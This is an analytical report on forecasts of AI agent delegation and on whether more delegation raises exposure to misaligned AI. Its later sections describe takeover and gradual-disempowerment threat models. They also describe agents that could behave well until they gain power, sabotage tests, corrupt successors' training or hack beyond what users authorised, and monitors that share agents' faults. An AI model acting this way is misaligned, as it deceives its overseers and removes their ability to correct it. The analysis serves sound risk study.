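In customer service, Gartner forecasts that agents will resolve 80% of common issues without human help by 2029. This is closer to a share of the work, but it covers only common issues. If those make up 60% of all enquiries, agents would resolve 48% of the total. Many of those enquiries also involve no decision. An agent makes a decision when it chooses whether to refund a lost parcel, but not when it tells a customer when a parcel will arrive. Gartner also predicts that by 2028, organisations that use several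 agents together for 80% of their customer-facing processes "will dominate", but this is a forecast about which companies will succeed, not how much work agents will do.

### Probabilities and dates

The Gartner forecasts don't include probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, collects numerical forecasts from a standing group of experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In the panel's first results, published in November 2025, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. On average, the experts gave a weight of 23% to a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030 and 28% to a slow one. An hour of assisted work may involve no delegated decisions. The experts also gave these answers before personal agents reached the mass market.

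Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events, collects a range of possible dates from each participant and combines them. For one of its best-known questions, participants forecast when a single AI system will pass four tests, including assembling a model car and passing for a human in a long conversation. In 2025, the combined median was in the early 2030s. The forecast is about ability, and a system could pass all four tests without anyone having given it permission to spend money.

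AI companies expect much faster change in their own work. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the companies expect agents to be developing their successors between 2027 and 2028 without humans directing, carrying out, reviewing or authorising the work. The companies know their unreleased models better than outsiders do, but they also benefit when investors expect rapid progress.

The AI researcher Ege Erdil gave a later forecast in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, November 2026), with a median of 2040 for full automation. Full automation may be a broader milestone than automated AI research, so the gap of more than ten years between the forecasts may overstate the disagreement. Erdil still gave about a 20% chance that AI progress would accelerate sharply enough to produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

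### Why the forecasts differ

Forecasters who expect rapid growth rely heavily on trends in what AI can do. Schumacher and colleagues cite METR's finding that the length of tasks AI can complete with at least 50% success has doubled every seven months since 2019. Pistillo and colleagues put the current doubling time for capabilities at roughly four months. Growth over four years would be more than 100-fold at the first rate and about 4,000-fold at the second.

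A 50% success rate, however, is far too low for an agent that spends money. In Visa's trial, 57% of shopping trips succeeded. Small errors also add up over a long job. An agent that gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time gets all ten right only 60% of the time. Success rates on whole jobs are therefore more informative than the length of the longest job an agent can sometimes finish. In November, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own.

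Even a reliable agent will sometimes buy the wrong thing, and someone has to bear the loss. Landymore links to a TechCrunch report from November that more banks say customers who use agents must bear any losses themselves, even after a hack. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which Schumacher and colleagues describe, uses digital signatures to link a user's instruction, the basket and the payment. This record could prove that the user asked for running shoes under $120, but it wouldn't settle who pays for the return if the agent chose badly. Gartner expects insurers to shape companies' AI rules by 2030 through the conditions they set for liability cover. For now, Meta and OpenAI require users to approve each purchase. If they dropped that requirement for large orders, it would suggest that they expected losses from mistakes to be manageable.

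People may also want to keep choosing for themselves. In the survey that Wahba reports, more than twice as many people had used AI for shopping as trusted it with a transaction, which suggests that people will get help from AI with shopping sooner than they will let it buy for them. Landymore reports that the marketing director Bryan MacDonald argued that shopping isn't really a problem that needs solving. But habits change, and Bain points out that riding in a stranger's car once seemed unthinkable. Stripe's Ernie Tedeschi said that people who buy through agents seem to be coming back.

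Bain and Morgan Stanley both expect delegation to depend on the type of purchase. Bain thinks people will hand over the search for cheap batteries before they hand over clothes or travel. According to 金融界's report on its September note, Morgan Stanley expects people to stay more involved in choosing holidays and takeaway meals than in booking taxi rides, where price and waiting time matter most. In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, however, people were more willing than average to delegate an entire travel task. They were imagining an AI that could do the whole job, so some of today's reluctance to delegate travel may reflect doubts about agents' ability more than a love of planning trips.

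The time people spend checking agents' work can either slow delegation or speed it up. Pistillo and colleagues argue that it speeds up delegation in AI research, because human steps limit the pace of the whole process (Amdahl's law). If people's steps take 10% of the original working time and agents finish everything else instantly, the work can go at most ten times as fast. Cutting the human part to 5% raises the limit to twenty times. Each further cut of the same size raises the limit by more, and a company that keeps its reviewers risks falling behind one that doesn't.

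Shoppers are under no such pressure. If an agent saves a shopper 20 minutes of searching but its choice takes 15 minutes to check, the shopper gains only five minutes. The shopper may then stop using the agent, or keep using it without checking. Programmers using Claude Code approved 97% of its permission requests, which suggests that many people will stop checking.

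## How accurate were earlier forecasts of automation?

Forecasters have mostly overestimated how much money and work people would hand over to software, sometimes by a factor of four or more. In recent years they have also underestimated how fast AI systems would improve. Some forecasts were too vague to check, including one that closely resembles today's forecasts about agents.

### Gartner's 5% of all transactions

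Gartner (2015) predicted that "autonomous software agents outside of human control" would take part in 5% of all economic transactions by 2020. Gartner gave no starting figure or data source, and it didn't define a transaction. A card payment, a share trade and a monthly wage could each count as one, and the total would depend heavily on which of them someone checking the forecast included.

Gartner's forecast was about agents that would "hold value themselves" and offer services such as banking and insurance on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers share. Gartner described existing agents as automated but not fully autonomous, because people controlled the corporate, legal and financial systems around them. Campus Technology's *Tech Trends* (2015) also took the forecast to mean that one transaction in 20 would include an agent with funds of its own. If the forecast had covered all automated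 agents, it may already have been true when Gartner published it, because trading programs were buying and selling shares in huge numbers.

On this strict reading, the forecast was wrong. Programs that owned money and that nobody controlled were rare in 2020, and most of the world's purchases, wages and transfers didn't involve them. Even Muse and Dots wouldn't qualify today, because they pay with a user's card and the user can withdraw permission.

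Three months later, Gartner (2016) made a narrower forecast that "smart machines" would make 5% of digital purchases in China by 2020, up from almost none. In the first of Gartner's three stages, a person tells a device such as Amazon's Echo speaker to place an order. In the second, the machine buys under a standing permission. In the third, it predicts what the user needs and buys it, although the user can still step in. A total covering all three stages would mix purchases that people chose with purchases that machines chose. Bain puts agents' share of online purchases worldwide at only 0.4% in 2026, so 5% in 2020 was almost certainly too high unless spoken orders and automatic repeat orders made up nearly all of it.

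In October 2016, Gartner analyst Brian Prentice argued that full autonomy might be neither possible nor desirable, and pointed out that self-driving cars still needed a person as the final backup (Gartner, 2016).

Another prediction on the 2015 list was more accurate. Gartner expected a "robo-boss" to supervise more than 3 million workers by 2018, using measures of output and customers' ratings. Uber told investors that it had 3.9 million drivers at the end of 2018, and its software assigned their trips and tracked their ratings. If that counts as supervision, Uber's drivers alone were enough to fulfill the forecast.

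### The share of work that machines do

The World Economic Forum's forecasts are easier to check, because it has repeatedly forecast machines' share of work and later reported it. In the Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2018* (2018), large employers estimated that machines accounted for an average of 29% of the hours spent on work tasks in 2018, and expected this to reach 42% in 2022. The Forum's estimate for 2025 was 52%, according to the Star Tribune's *Machines to handle over half workplace tasks by 2025* (2018).

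The World Economic Forum (2020) again expected machines to do as many work tasks as people by 2025. Employers put machines' share of tasks at about a third in 2020, The Star's *Machines to 'do half of all work tasks by 2025'* (2020) reported. The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2023* (2023) put the share at 34%, one percentage point higher than in 2020, and acknowledged that automation had been slower than employers had expected. Employers now expected the share to reach 42% by 2027, the same level that employers in 2018 had expected by 2022.

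| Forecast | Machines' expected share | What employers later reported |
|---|---|---|
| Made in 2018, for 2022 | 42% | 34%, in the 2023 report |
| Made in 2018, for 2025 | 52% | 22% mainly technology, 30% people and technology combined |
| Made in 2020, for 2025 | 47% | As above |
| Made in 2023, for 2027 | 42% | Not yet due |
| Made in 2025, for 2030 | 34% mainly technology, 33% combined | Not yet due |

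Between the 2018 and 2023 reports, machines' share rose by 5 points instead of the 13 that employers had expected. A forecast that the share would stay at 29% would have been more accurate.

The forecasts for 2025 are harder to score because the World Economic Forum changed its categories. Its *Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025) divides tasks into those completed mainly by people, mainly by technology, or by a combination of the two. Employers put the shares at 47% for people, 22% for technology and 30% for the combination, according to *WEF Future of Jobs Report 2025 Highlights*. The machines' share is therefore 22% if none of the combined work is counted as theirs, 37% if half of it is, and 52%, the figure forecast in 2018, if all of it is. In the earlier surveys, employers had to divide shared work between people and machines themselves, and we don't know how they did it.

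The older question was also flawed, because it equated work that cannot be automated with work that people do. In 2023, the Forum asked what proportion of the time spent on a task "cannot be automated" and is "thus" spent by the human workforce (World Economic Forum, 2023). A company that could automate its payroll but still employed clerks to do it could not answer correctly. Some employers may have answered based on what machines could do, and others based on what machines actually did.

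Both the forecasts and the outcomes are therefore employers' opinions, and the employers changed from one survey to the next. The World Economic Forum surveyed 300 companies with 8 million workers in 2020, 803 with 11.3 million in 2023 (*Future of jobs report 2023*), and over 1,000 with more than 14 million in 2025 (*The Future of Jobs Report 2025*). A one-point change could easily come from a different mix of companies.

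The category closest to delegated decisions is "reasoning and decision-making". In 2018, employers estimated that machines did 19% of this work and would do 28% by 2022 (the 2018 report's summary gives 18% and 27%). In 2023, employers expected 35% by 2027 (World Economic Forum, 2023). The 19% predates today's agents, so it presumably refers to older software such as credit scoring.

### Automated investment advisers

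Automated investment advisers, or robo-advisers, are a closer precedent for handing money to an agent. A customer answers questions about goals and risk, and the software chooses, buys and rebalances a mix of funds without asking about each trade. In June 2015, the consultancy A.T. Kearney forecast that robo-advisers would manage $2.2 trillion in the United States by 2020, a figure KPMG (2016) repeated.

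Estimates of the outcome vary. Aite Group's *U.S. Digital Investment Management Market Monitor* (2021) put American assets at $460 billion at the end of 2020, while the second-quarter edition of Backend Benchmarking's *Robo Report* (2021) put them at $631 billion. Kearney's forecast was therefore 3.5 to 4.8 times too high. Other firms' forecasts ranged from far too high to too low.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Compared with $460 billion to $631 billion in the US |
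|---|---|---|
| BI Intelligence | About $8 trillion worldwide by 2020 | Far too high, unless other countries held over $7 trillion |
| A.T. Kearney | $2.2 trillion in the US by 2020 | 3.5 to 4.8 times too high |
| Cerulli | $489 billion by 2020 | Within the range |
| S&P Global Market Intelligence | Over $450 billion by the end of 2021 | Reached about a year early |
| MyPrivateBanking | $255 billion worldwide by 2020 | Too low, since the US alone had more |

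Kocianski's *THE ROBO-ADVISING REPORT* gives the highest forecast, which would have been about 10% of all the money that wealth managers looked after. InvestmentNews' *2,500% asset growth projected for robo-advice platforms* (2015) reports Cerulli's forecast, and FinanceFeeds' *Will robo-advisory firms survive sharing the market with big banks?* reports the lowest. The comparisons are approximate because firms disagree on what counts as a robo-adviser. The largest service, run by the fund company Vanguard, managed $212 billion at the end of 2020 with human advisers involved, according to InvestmentNews' *Top 5 largest robo-advisers by AUM*. Excluding it would cut Backend Benchmarking's total by roughly a third and could make Cerulli's otherwise good forecast a poor one.

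Kearney had also surveyed 4,000 consumers with money to invest. InvestmentNews' *Most investors likely to use robo-advice* (2015) reported that 14% were very or extremely likely to use such a service and 36% were "somewhat likely" to. The majority in the headline includes both groups. Only one in five respondents had heard of robo-advisers.

In The Globe and Mail's *Waiting for the robo-revolution* (2020), Matthias Memminger, a partner at Bain, blamed the shortfall on how few people would make the "leap of faith" of trusting an algorithm. The newspaper added that the target customers, people in their twenties and thirties, didn't have much to invest yet. InvestmentNews' *Schwab's decision to shut down Intelligent Portfolios Premium analyzed* (2026) argues that the first robo-advisers never gave advice and only turned a short questionnaire into a portfolio. Customers who wanted help with taxes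 or an inheritance still needed a person.

Established firms then copied the technology and added human advisers. Morningstar (2025) counted only one robo-adviser that offered no contact with a person. By then, JPMorgan had closed its service because of weak demand, and Goldman Sachs had sold its own. Digital advisers managed between $634 billion and $754 billion in 2024, about a third of what Kearney had expected four years earlier. Combining software with human advisers hasn't always worked either. In December 2025, the broker Charles Schwab decided to close its combined service (InvestmentNews' *As Schwab shutters hybrid robo*).

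### Shopping by voice

In 2018, OC&C Strategy Consultants forecast that Americans' spending through voice assistants would grow from $1.8 billion in 2017 to $40 billion in 2022 (*Voice Shopping to Reach $40 Billion in U.S*, 2018). OC&C expected the share of households with a smart speaker to rise about fourfold, from 13% to 55%. To reach $40 billion, the average household with a speaker would also have had to spend about five times as much by voice.

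Nobody seems to have published a total for 2022, so we don't know how far off the forecast was, but plenty of evidence indicates that the error was large. In a 2020 survey cited by Fortune (2022), 2% of people regularly shopped by voice and 63% had no interest in doing so. A Wall Street Journal investigation, reprinted by Kanebridge News as *Alexa Is in Millions of Households—and Amazon Is Losing Billions*, found that people mostly used Echo speakers for free features such as alarms and weather reports. Amazon's devices business, which also includes the Kindle and other products, lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021.

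There had been early signs that few people shopped by voice. In 2018, the news site The Information reported that only about 2% of people with an Alexa speaker had bought anything through it that year, and that 90% of those who tried it didn't do so again. Amazon disputed the figures but gave no others (Quartz's *Almost no Alexa owners have bought anything with their voice*, 2018). Surveys had produced much higher numbers. In one from 2017, 57% of owners said they had ordered something with their speaker (MarTech's *Amazon internal data suggest ‘voice-commerce’ virtually nonexistent*, 2018). Some of the gap may come from people who had ordered only once, or who counted adding milk to a shopping list as an order.

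Amazon's announcements didn't show how much people bought by voice. The company said that voice orders in the 2018 holiday season had tripled from a year earlier, but *Amazon Says Alexa Voice Shopping Tripled During 2018 Holiday Season* (Reisinger, 2018) reports no number of orders. Inside the company, the Echo team could claim part of the money customers spent elsewhere at Amazon after buying a speaker. If someone bought an Echo and a Fire TV stick and then subscribed to Amazon Prime, both product teams could claim revenue from the same subscription.

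Voice shopping is an imperfect guide to shopping by AI agents, because a speaker without a screen can't show a shopper pairs of shoes side by side, while an agent can compare hundreds and display its choice. But shoppers may have some of the same doubts about both. Someone who won't let a speaker pick a brand of batteries may not trust an agent to choose a laptop.

### What the 47% figure meant

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were in occupations at high risk of computerisation, meaning a probability above 70%. This is the best-known number in the field, and it is often misquoted as a forecast of job losses. With a group of machine learning researchers, Frey and Osborne first judged whether each of 70 occupations could be fully automated. They then trained an algorithm on those judgements to estimate a probability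 for each of 702 occupations, based on characteristics such as the need for dexterity, originality or persuasion.

Frey and Osborne suggested that these jobs could be automated "perhaps over the next decade or two", but did not try to predict how many would be. That number depends on wages, laws and what customers accept, which their method left out. Counting the jobs that disappeared by 2023 or 2033 therefore can't prove the 47% estimate right or wrong.

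*The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), by Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn, estimated that 9% of American jobs were at high risk, far fewer than Frey and Osborne had estimated. It used a survey of what individual workers did, because people with the same job title often do different tasks. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping clerks a 98% probability of automation, but only 24% of the clerks in the survey could do their work without teamwork or face-to-face contact. The survey method has its own bias toward underestimating risk, since workers who report talking to customers all day may be describing something their employer could drop.

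Employment data partly support these estimates. In *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021), Alexandre Georgieff and Anna Milanez of the OECD tracked employment in 21 countries from 2012 to 2019, using risk estimates built in a similar way. Employment grew by 6% in high-risk occupations and 18% in low-risk ones. The estimates helped predict which jobs would grow more slowly, but employment in the high-risk group as a whole didn't shrink.

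### Forecasts that were too slow

By contrast, some recent forecasts underestimated what AI would be able to do. In August 2021, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best AI scores on four tests by June 2022. The best system then scored about 7% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters expected 12.7%, and the result was 50.3%. They also expected 57.1% on an exam covering 57 subjects, and the result was 67.5%. Their forecasts were roughly right for recognising actions in videos and slightly too high for correctly classifying images altered to fool a model.

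In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, who had excellent records on short-term political and economic questions, gave this a 2.3% chance on average, and AI specialists gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

These questions were precise, the starting points were known and most of the horizons were short. That made errors easy to detect, but the forecasters still missed. Their errors ran in the opposite direction to those of Kearney and OC&C. A test score rises as soon as one laboratory builds a better system, whereas voice shopping needed millions of households to change a habit. Forecasts of activity can also be too slow. Cloudflare's chief executive expected bots to overtake people on the web in 2027, but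 by the broad measure he later used, they were already ahead.

### Studies of many forecasts

Individual cases are misleading because journalists are more likely to revisit a spectacular miss than a forecast that was 10% off. Richard Albright avoided this problem in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002) by scoring all 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in 1967 as very likely by the end of the century. Reviewers judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, but about 80% of those in computing and communications. Most of the forecasts were about whether a technology would exist, which is easier to predict than how much money would pass through it.

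Measured accuracy also depends on who scores the predictions. The inventor Ray Kurzweil rated 86% of his predictions for 2009 as correct or essentially correct. The researcher Stuart Armstrong had volunteers score Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, from the same 1999 book, and they judged 24% true or weakly true. The 2019 predictions looked ten years further ahead, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to generous self-scoring.

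In 2016, Gartner's chief of research, Daryl Plummer, cited 78% accuracy for its earlier predictions, according to CMO's *Gartner’s 10 strategic predictions for 2017….and beyond*, which doesn't list the predictions or explain how they were scored. The scoring rules matter because a scorer could mark the forecast about transactions as wrong, mark it as right because of trading programs, or drop it as too vague, and each choice would give a different hit rate. Tech Monitor reports that Gartner defends its work by pointing to rigorous peer review. Review before publication can catch weak reasoning, but it can't establish whether a prediction came true.

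The research firm Forrester does publish such checks. Its *How Accurate Were Our Predictions For 2025?* (2025) reviews a prediction that fewer than 20% of enterprises would bet on "product-led growth", a marketing strategy. In the firm's 2024 survey, 25% of respondents called it a top priority, and a year later 13% did. Forrester assessed its own predictions, but readers can follow how it did so.

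Longer-range forecasts are harder to study. *How Feasible Is Long-Range Forecasting?* (2019), by Luke Muehlhauser of the funder Open Philanthropy, found few old forecasts that were precise enough to score and almost none that gave probabilities. Any hit rate for long-range forecasts therefore covers only an unusually careful minority of them.

### Why some forecasts did better

Cerulli's forecast was much more accurate than Kearney's, although it predicted faster growth. Cerulli expected a 26-fold rise from $18.7 billion in 2015. Kearney expected robo-advisers' share of investable assets to rise 11-fold, from 0.5% to 5.6%, according to Euromoney's *Fintech*. But Kearney's forecast of $2.2 trillion implies a starting amount of nearly $200 billion, ten times Cerulli's. Kearney may have used a broader definition, but much of its error came from this higher starting amount.

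OC&C's starting figure also looks weak. The US had about 126 million households in 2017. If 13% had a speaker, 36% of those shopped with it and each shopper spent $300 a year, as OC&C estimated, the total is almost exactly $1.8 billion, so the baseline was probably calculated from survey answers rather than recorded sales. If the 36% is replaced with The Information's 2%, the baseline falls to about $100 million, and reaching $40 billion would have required 400-fold growth in five years.

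A forecast with intermediate values lets readers catch this kind of error early. Kearney expected $300 billion in 2016. By August 2017, S&P Global Market Intelligence (2017) estimated that the true figure had been roughly $100 billion, so anyone relying on the $2.2 trillion forecast had three years to adjust. Gartner's *Top 10 Strategic Predictions for 2015 and Beyond* advised clients to watch "near-term flags" for the same reason, but this works only if someone measures the forecast quantity. Sales figures for 2027 could test EMARKETER's forecast of AI-driven sales in this way, but there is still no measurement for any year to compare with Gartner's forecast of 15% of work decisions.

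## Does more delegation mean more exposure to misaligned AI?

More delegation increases the harm that misaligned agents could do, unless limits and oversight improve fast enough to offset it. Delegation doesn't in itself make an agent more likely to misbehave. The danger from a rising share of delegated decisions depends on what agents can access, how often they act harmfully and how quickly people can stop them.

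### From useful work to lasting power

A misaligned system can do harm only with the means it has. Stein points out that an agent with only reasoning tools can deceive its user but can't act by itself. Agents in commercial use have already deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records by mistake, because they had tools that could do so. A misaligned agent with the same tools could do the same damage on purpose.

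Ordinary deployment provides these means, so a misaligned system doesn't need to steal them. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano explained why in the essay *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019). Developers train AI systems by keeping whatever performs well. A system that sought influence for its own ends would also perform well, because people give more work to systems that do a good job. It could offer useful services and sensible advice for years without giving its users any reason to suspect it.

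Christiano didn't know how often training would produce such systems. Many different goals could lead a system to seek influence, which makes the problem more likely. But training changes systems gradually, so developers might get one that does roughly what they intend before any system is sophisticated enough to fake doing so.

Competition pushes firms to delegate more. Pistillo and colleagues report that AI companies expect an early lead in using AI to build AI to become a lasting one, so every pause for human review puts that lead at risk. Christiano expected countries to face similar pressure, since a country that held back could fall behind economically and militarily.

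Taking work back from an agent gets harder as people lose the time or skill to do it. If an agent decides 50,000 refund requests a week and a person would need five minutes for each, replacing the agent would take about 104 full-time employees. If the company has kept only ten, they would need more than ten weeks to decide one week's requests, and they may have forgotten how to handle the unusual ones.

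In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined an extreme case in which people delegate all their work to 100 billion AI workers. People would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI workers would be powerful enough to stop anyone who tried to reverse the change.

### How people could lose control

*What failure looks like* describes two ways that delegating to AI could end badly. In the first, companies and governments use AI to pursue goals that are easy to measure, and the measures gradually diverge from what people care about. For example, a police force could lower the number of complaints by suppressing them. People fix the worst measures for a while, but the systems eventually become too complex for anyone to correct. This could happen even if no AI system seeks power.

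In the second, influence-seeking systems cooperate until society could no longer recover if many of them failed at once. At that point they have less to gain from cooperating. A war or a serious cyberattack could set off the first failures, which would then spread. Christiano also warned that if people were good at fixing small failures, they might see no medium-sized ones to warn them beforehand.

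In 2025, Kulveit and colleagues introduced the term "gradual disempowerment" for a slower process, in which people permanently lose influence without any sudden jump in what AI can do. Businesses and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation, and that dependence shrinks as AI takes over more of the work. Kulveit and colleagues want research on protecting human influence and on estimating how much people have already lost. One could, for instance, track the share of national income that AI earns, or the share of large spending decisions that no person makes. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progress will continue uninterrupted. If progress stalled, people might lose only some of their influence.

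Pistillo and colleagues focus on delegation inside AI companies, where they fear a "misalignment cycle". An agent that helps to build the next model could tamper with that model's training data or reward signals so that the new model shares the agent's goals. The agent could also sabotage the tests that would reveal this. The new model would be more capable and help to build its own successor.

This is a prediction. Pistillo and colleagues cite attempts to hack government websites and other companies as evidence that misaligned agents already act, but hacking is different from corrupting a successor. Their evidence that a company might not notice misalignment is stronger, because standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish normal models from ones that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. If the cycle did occur, spending limits would be a poor measure of the danger,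 since an agent that never bought anything could affect every later model.

### Putting exposure into numbers

Exposure, weighted by how likely the harm is, is the product of three quantities:

value within reach × chance of harmful action × share of harm not stopped in time

Exposure, as used so far, combines the first and third. Including the chance as well gives an expected loss. Exposure and expected loss can move in opposite directions, as a hypothetical firm shows.

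| | Value within reach | Chance of harmful action per year | Share not stopped in time | Exposure | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | $100,000 | 1% | 50% | $50,000 | $500 |
| The firm delegates more, to a more reliable agent | $300,000 | 0.2% | 50% | $150,000 | $300 |
| The firm then cuts back on review | $300,000 | 0.2% | 90% | $270,000 | $540 |

The second row is better on average, although its worst case is three times as bad. In the third row, the firm loses that improvement without delegating more.

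The firm can look up what its agents can access and test how much harm its reviewers stop. The chance that an agent will act harmfully is much harder to estimate, because a misaligned agent might behave well until it has more to gain. People who disagree about that chance can still agree on the other two factors.

### When agents fail together

Suppose 10,000 people each let an agent spend up to $500 a month without approval. Each agent has a 1% chance per month of failing and wasting its whole limit. Each month, the agents can spend up to $5 million in total, and the expected loss is $50,000.

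If the agents fail independently, about 100 fail each month, and the loss is between $40,000 and $60,000 in roughly 19 months out of 20. A payment company could budget for that. If the agents only fail all at once, the expected monthly loss is still $50,000, but it comes from a 1% chance each month of losing the full $5 million.

Past losses can be a misleading guide to risk. Agents that fail together have an 89% chance of losing nothing in a year, while independent agents lose about $600,000. Someone comparing their first-year losses would probably trust the agents that fail together, even though they are more dangerous.

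Real agents probably fall between these cases. Stein notes that many agents run on the same few models, so one faulty update could cause the same failure in all of them. If a tenth of each agent's 1% risk came from such a shared cause, the group would lose about $45,000 in almost every month and have a one in 1,000 chance each month of losing everything. The possible loss grows with the number of users. A $500 allowance for each of Muse's 11 million accounts would expose $5.5 billion to a single faulty update, although Meta's approval rule prevents this for now.

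Misaligned agents might also fail at the same time without a faulty update. In the scenario Christiano describes, influence-seeking systems would all have reason to stop cooperating at the same moment, when people could no longer recover.

Automated checks can also share the agents' faults. Suppose a monitor stops 90% of the harmful spending in tests, which would cut the expected loss from $50,000 to $5,000. If the monitor runs on the same model as the agents and fails whenever they do, the expected loss is still $50,000.

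### Can people take the powers back?

An agent's powers usually belong to someone else, who can withdraw them. A shopper can remove a card, a bank can cancel a token, and an AI company can switch off a model for all its users at once. Few human employees are so easy to stop. Because others can withdraw an agent's powers, there is good reason not to treat its spending limit as money it owns.

But someone has to notice the problem and act quickly. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The company stopped the run 2.5 hours after that. An agent that acted every ten seconds could take 900 actions in those 2.5 hours. Many incidents at once would be worse. If a company had 5,000 flagged cases and its reviewers handled 50 a week, they would need almost two years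 to get through them all, although they could presumably work faster in an emergency.

The objection is therefore strong for shopping agents, because people can easily go back to buying shoes themselves. It is weaker for the company with 50,000 refund requests a week, which can switch off its agent at any time but can't do without it for long.

### Do small, reversible decisions add up to power?

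Most delegated decisions are minor, and people can undo many of them. A thousand agents that each approve $30 refunds for a different shop have less power than one agent with $30,000, because each can spend only its own shop's money and the shops keep separate records. Making actions reversible is also an established way to keep control of automated systems.

Small decisions can add up if one model makes them all with the same bias. Suppose 10,000 firms each spend $50,000 a month through agents built on one model, and the model shifts 2% of that spending to the same supplier. Each firm moves only $1,000 a month, which its auditor might never question, but the supplier gains $10 million a month. The firms could reverse the orders, but they would have no reason to because each one looks normal. They would discover the pattern only by pooling their records.

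Being able to reverse each decision also gives less protection when decisions build on one another. A company can cancel one order for parts, but after a year of such orders it may have designed its products around those parts.

### Will slow adoption keep people in control?

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. Factories took nearly 40 years to gain much from electric power, because owners first had to redesign buildings and working methods. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes can do serious harm. For example, most systems that predict people's behaviour for courts or insurers still use decades-old statistical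 methods.

They also expect organisations to test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. A robot that stole paperclips when told to fetch them as quickly as possible would never get more important work. They call the dangers of handing over whole processes a "natural check" on ceding control. Cruise, a self-driving car company, for example, deployed its cars aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind its more careful rival Waymo.

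Narayanan and Kapoor prefer audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and giving each system only the access it needs, rather than relying on people to approve every action. They think such approval either becomes a formality or makes the system lose out to a less safe competitor. The second problem is close to Christiano's point about competition. Their aim is to limit AI's power instead of depending on its good intentions, so figures on agents' powers matter to their approach as well.

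AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both that adoption will be slow and that people can control advanced AI without aligning it. Evidence from 2026 is mixed. Millions of people adopted Muse quickly, but its powers stayed limited. In AI research, however, Anthropic let Claude lead far more of the work within months.

Testing on minor tasks also has a gap, because it would catch the robot that steals paperclips but not a system that behaves well until it has more power. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception an engineering problem and note that developers can detect it by examining a model's internals and using other AI systems. Standard tests failed to identify models that had been deliberately misaligned, which suggests that engineers hadn't solved the problem by late 2026.

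The two authors exclude military AI from their case, and they accept that an agent controlling almost every consumer device could cause catastrophic data loss. Narayanan (2026) said in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds unless something like recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, breaks with past patterns.

Narayanan returned to this in a note that September, responding to Anthropic's figures on how much research Claude leads. He argued that delegating tasks is different from automating a whole process. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. People remain a bottleneck, which he welcomed because it gives them chances to oversee the work. He thought this could change if AI companies let AI improve itself without people. Pistillo and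 colleagues also fear AI improving itself, but they think the danger could start earlier, while people are still nominally in charge.

### Routes to power that nobody granted

A dangerous system might get resources by breaking into computers or persuading people, and a register of permissions would record neither. In the hacking attempts that Pistillo and colleagues cite, the agents went beyond what their users had authorised. A society could strictly limit every shopping agent and still suffer a serious attack from an agent in a research laboratory.

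Persuasion is harder to judge. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, quotes a study that found frontier AI more persuasive in conversation than the best-prepared experts the researchers could recruit. Training the experts didn't seem to close the gap. The study weakens the prediction but doesn't refute it, because changing someone's mind in a conversation is easier than getting them to hand over their savings.

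Low delegation therefore can't prove that society is safe. But delegated access can make the other routes easier. An agent with an employee's login, internet access and computing power can break into another system much more easily than one that can only answer questions.

### When delegation reduces harm

People make mistakes and commit fraud too, so handing a decision to a reliable agent can make it safer. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, the automated check caught far more of the dangerous ones than the human testers did, so relying on human approval alone would have let more of them through.

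The result doesn't show what would happen if the check itself were misaligned. A firm could reasonably delegate the check and keep a separate limit on how much damage an error could do. It would get the lower average loss without risking an unlimited one.

### What would change people's minds

The disagreement depends mostly on whether AI agents that behave well in minor tasks will also behave well with more power, and on whether people will still be able to step in if they behave badly.

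| Question | Evidence for more concern | Evidence for less concern |
|---|---|---|
| Do agents that pass tests stay safe when they gain power? | Agents pass their tests and later misuse new permissions | Tests reliably catch models that researchers have secretly made misaligned |
| Can firms still do without their agents? | Firms remove checks and backup staff to keep up with rivals | Firms switch agents off in drills and carry on working |
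| Do agents fail together? | One update causes the same harmful behaviour at many firms | Failures stay within one firm or one model |
| Do people still direct AI development? | Agents train and approve their successors without people | People keep enough points of oversight, and catch planted faults there |

The evidence so far on the first question supports concern, because tests have missed models with known faults. The evidence on the last question is more reassuring, because people at the leading companies still decide which models to train and release. There is too little evidence to judge the other two. A long record without a disaster wouldn't settle the matter, for the same reason that a good first year is weak evidence about agents that fail together.

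### A warning or only adoption

Two shops could both raise their agents' share of refund decisions from 20% to 60% and face very different potential losses. At the first, the agent can pay out up to $5,000 a day, staff check the total every evening, and they still handle enough cases themselves to take over from the agent. At the second, the agent can pay out up to $100,000 a day and also answers complaints about its own decisions, and an accountant checks the total once a week. The first shop could lose $5,000 before anyone noticed, and the second could lose $700,000.

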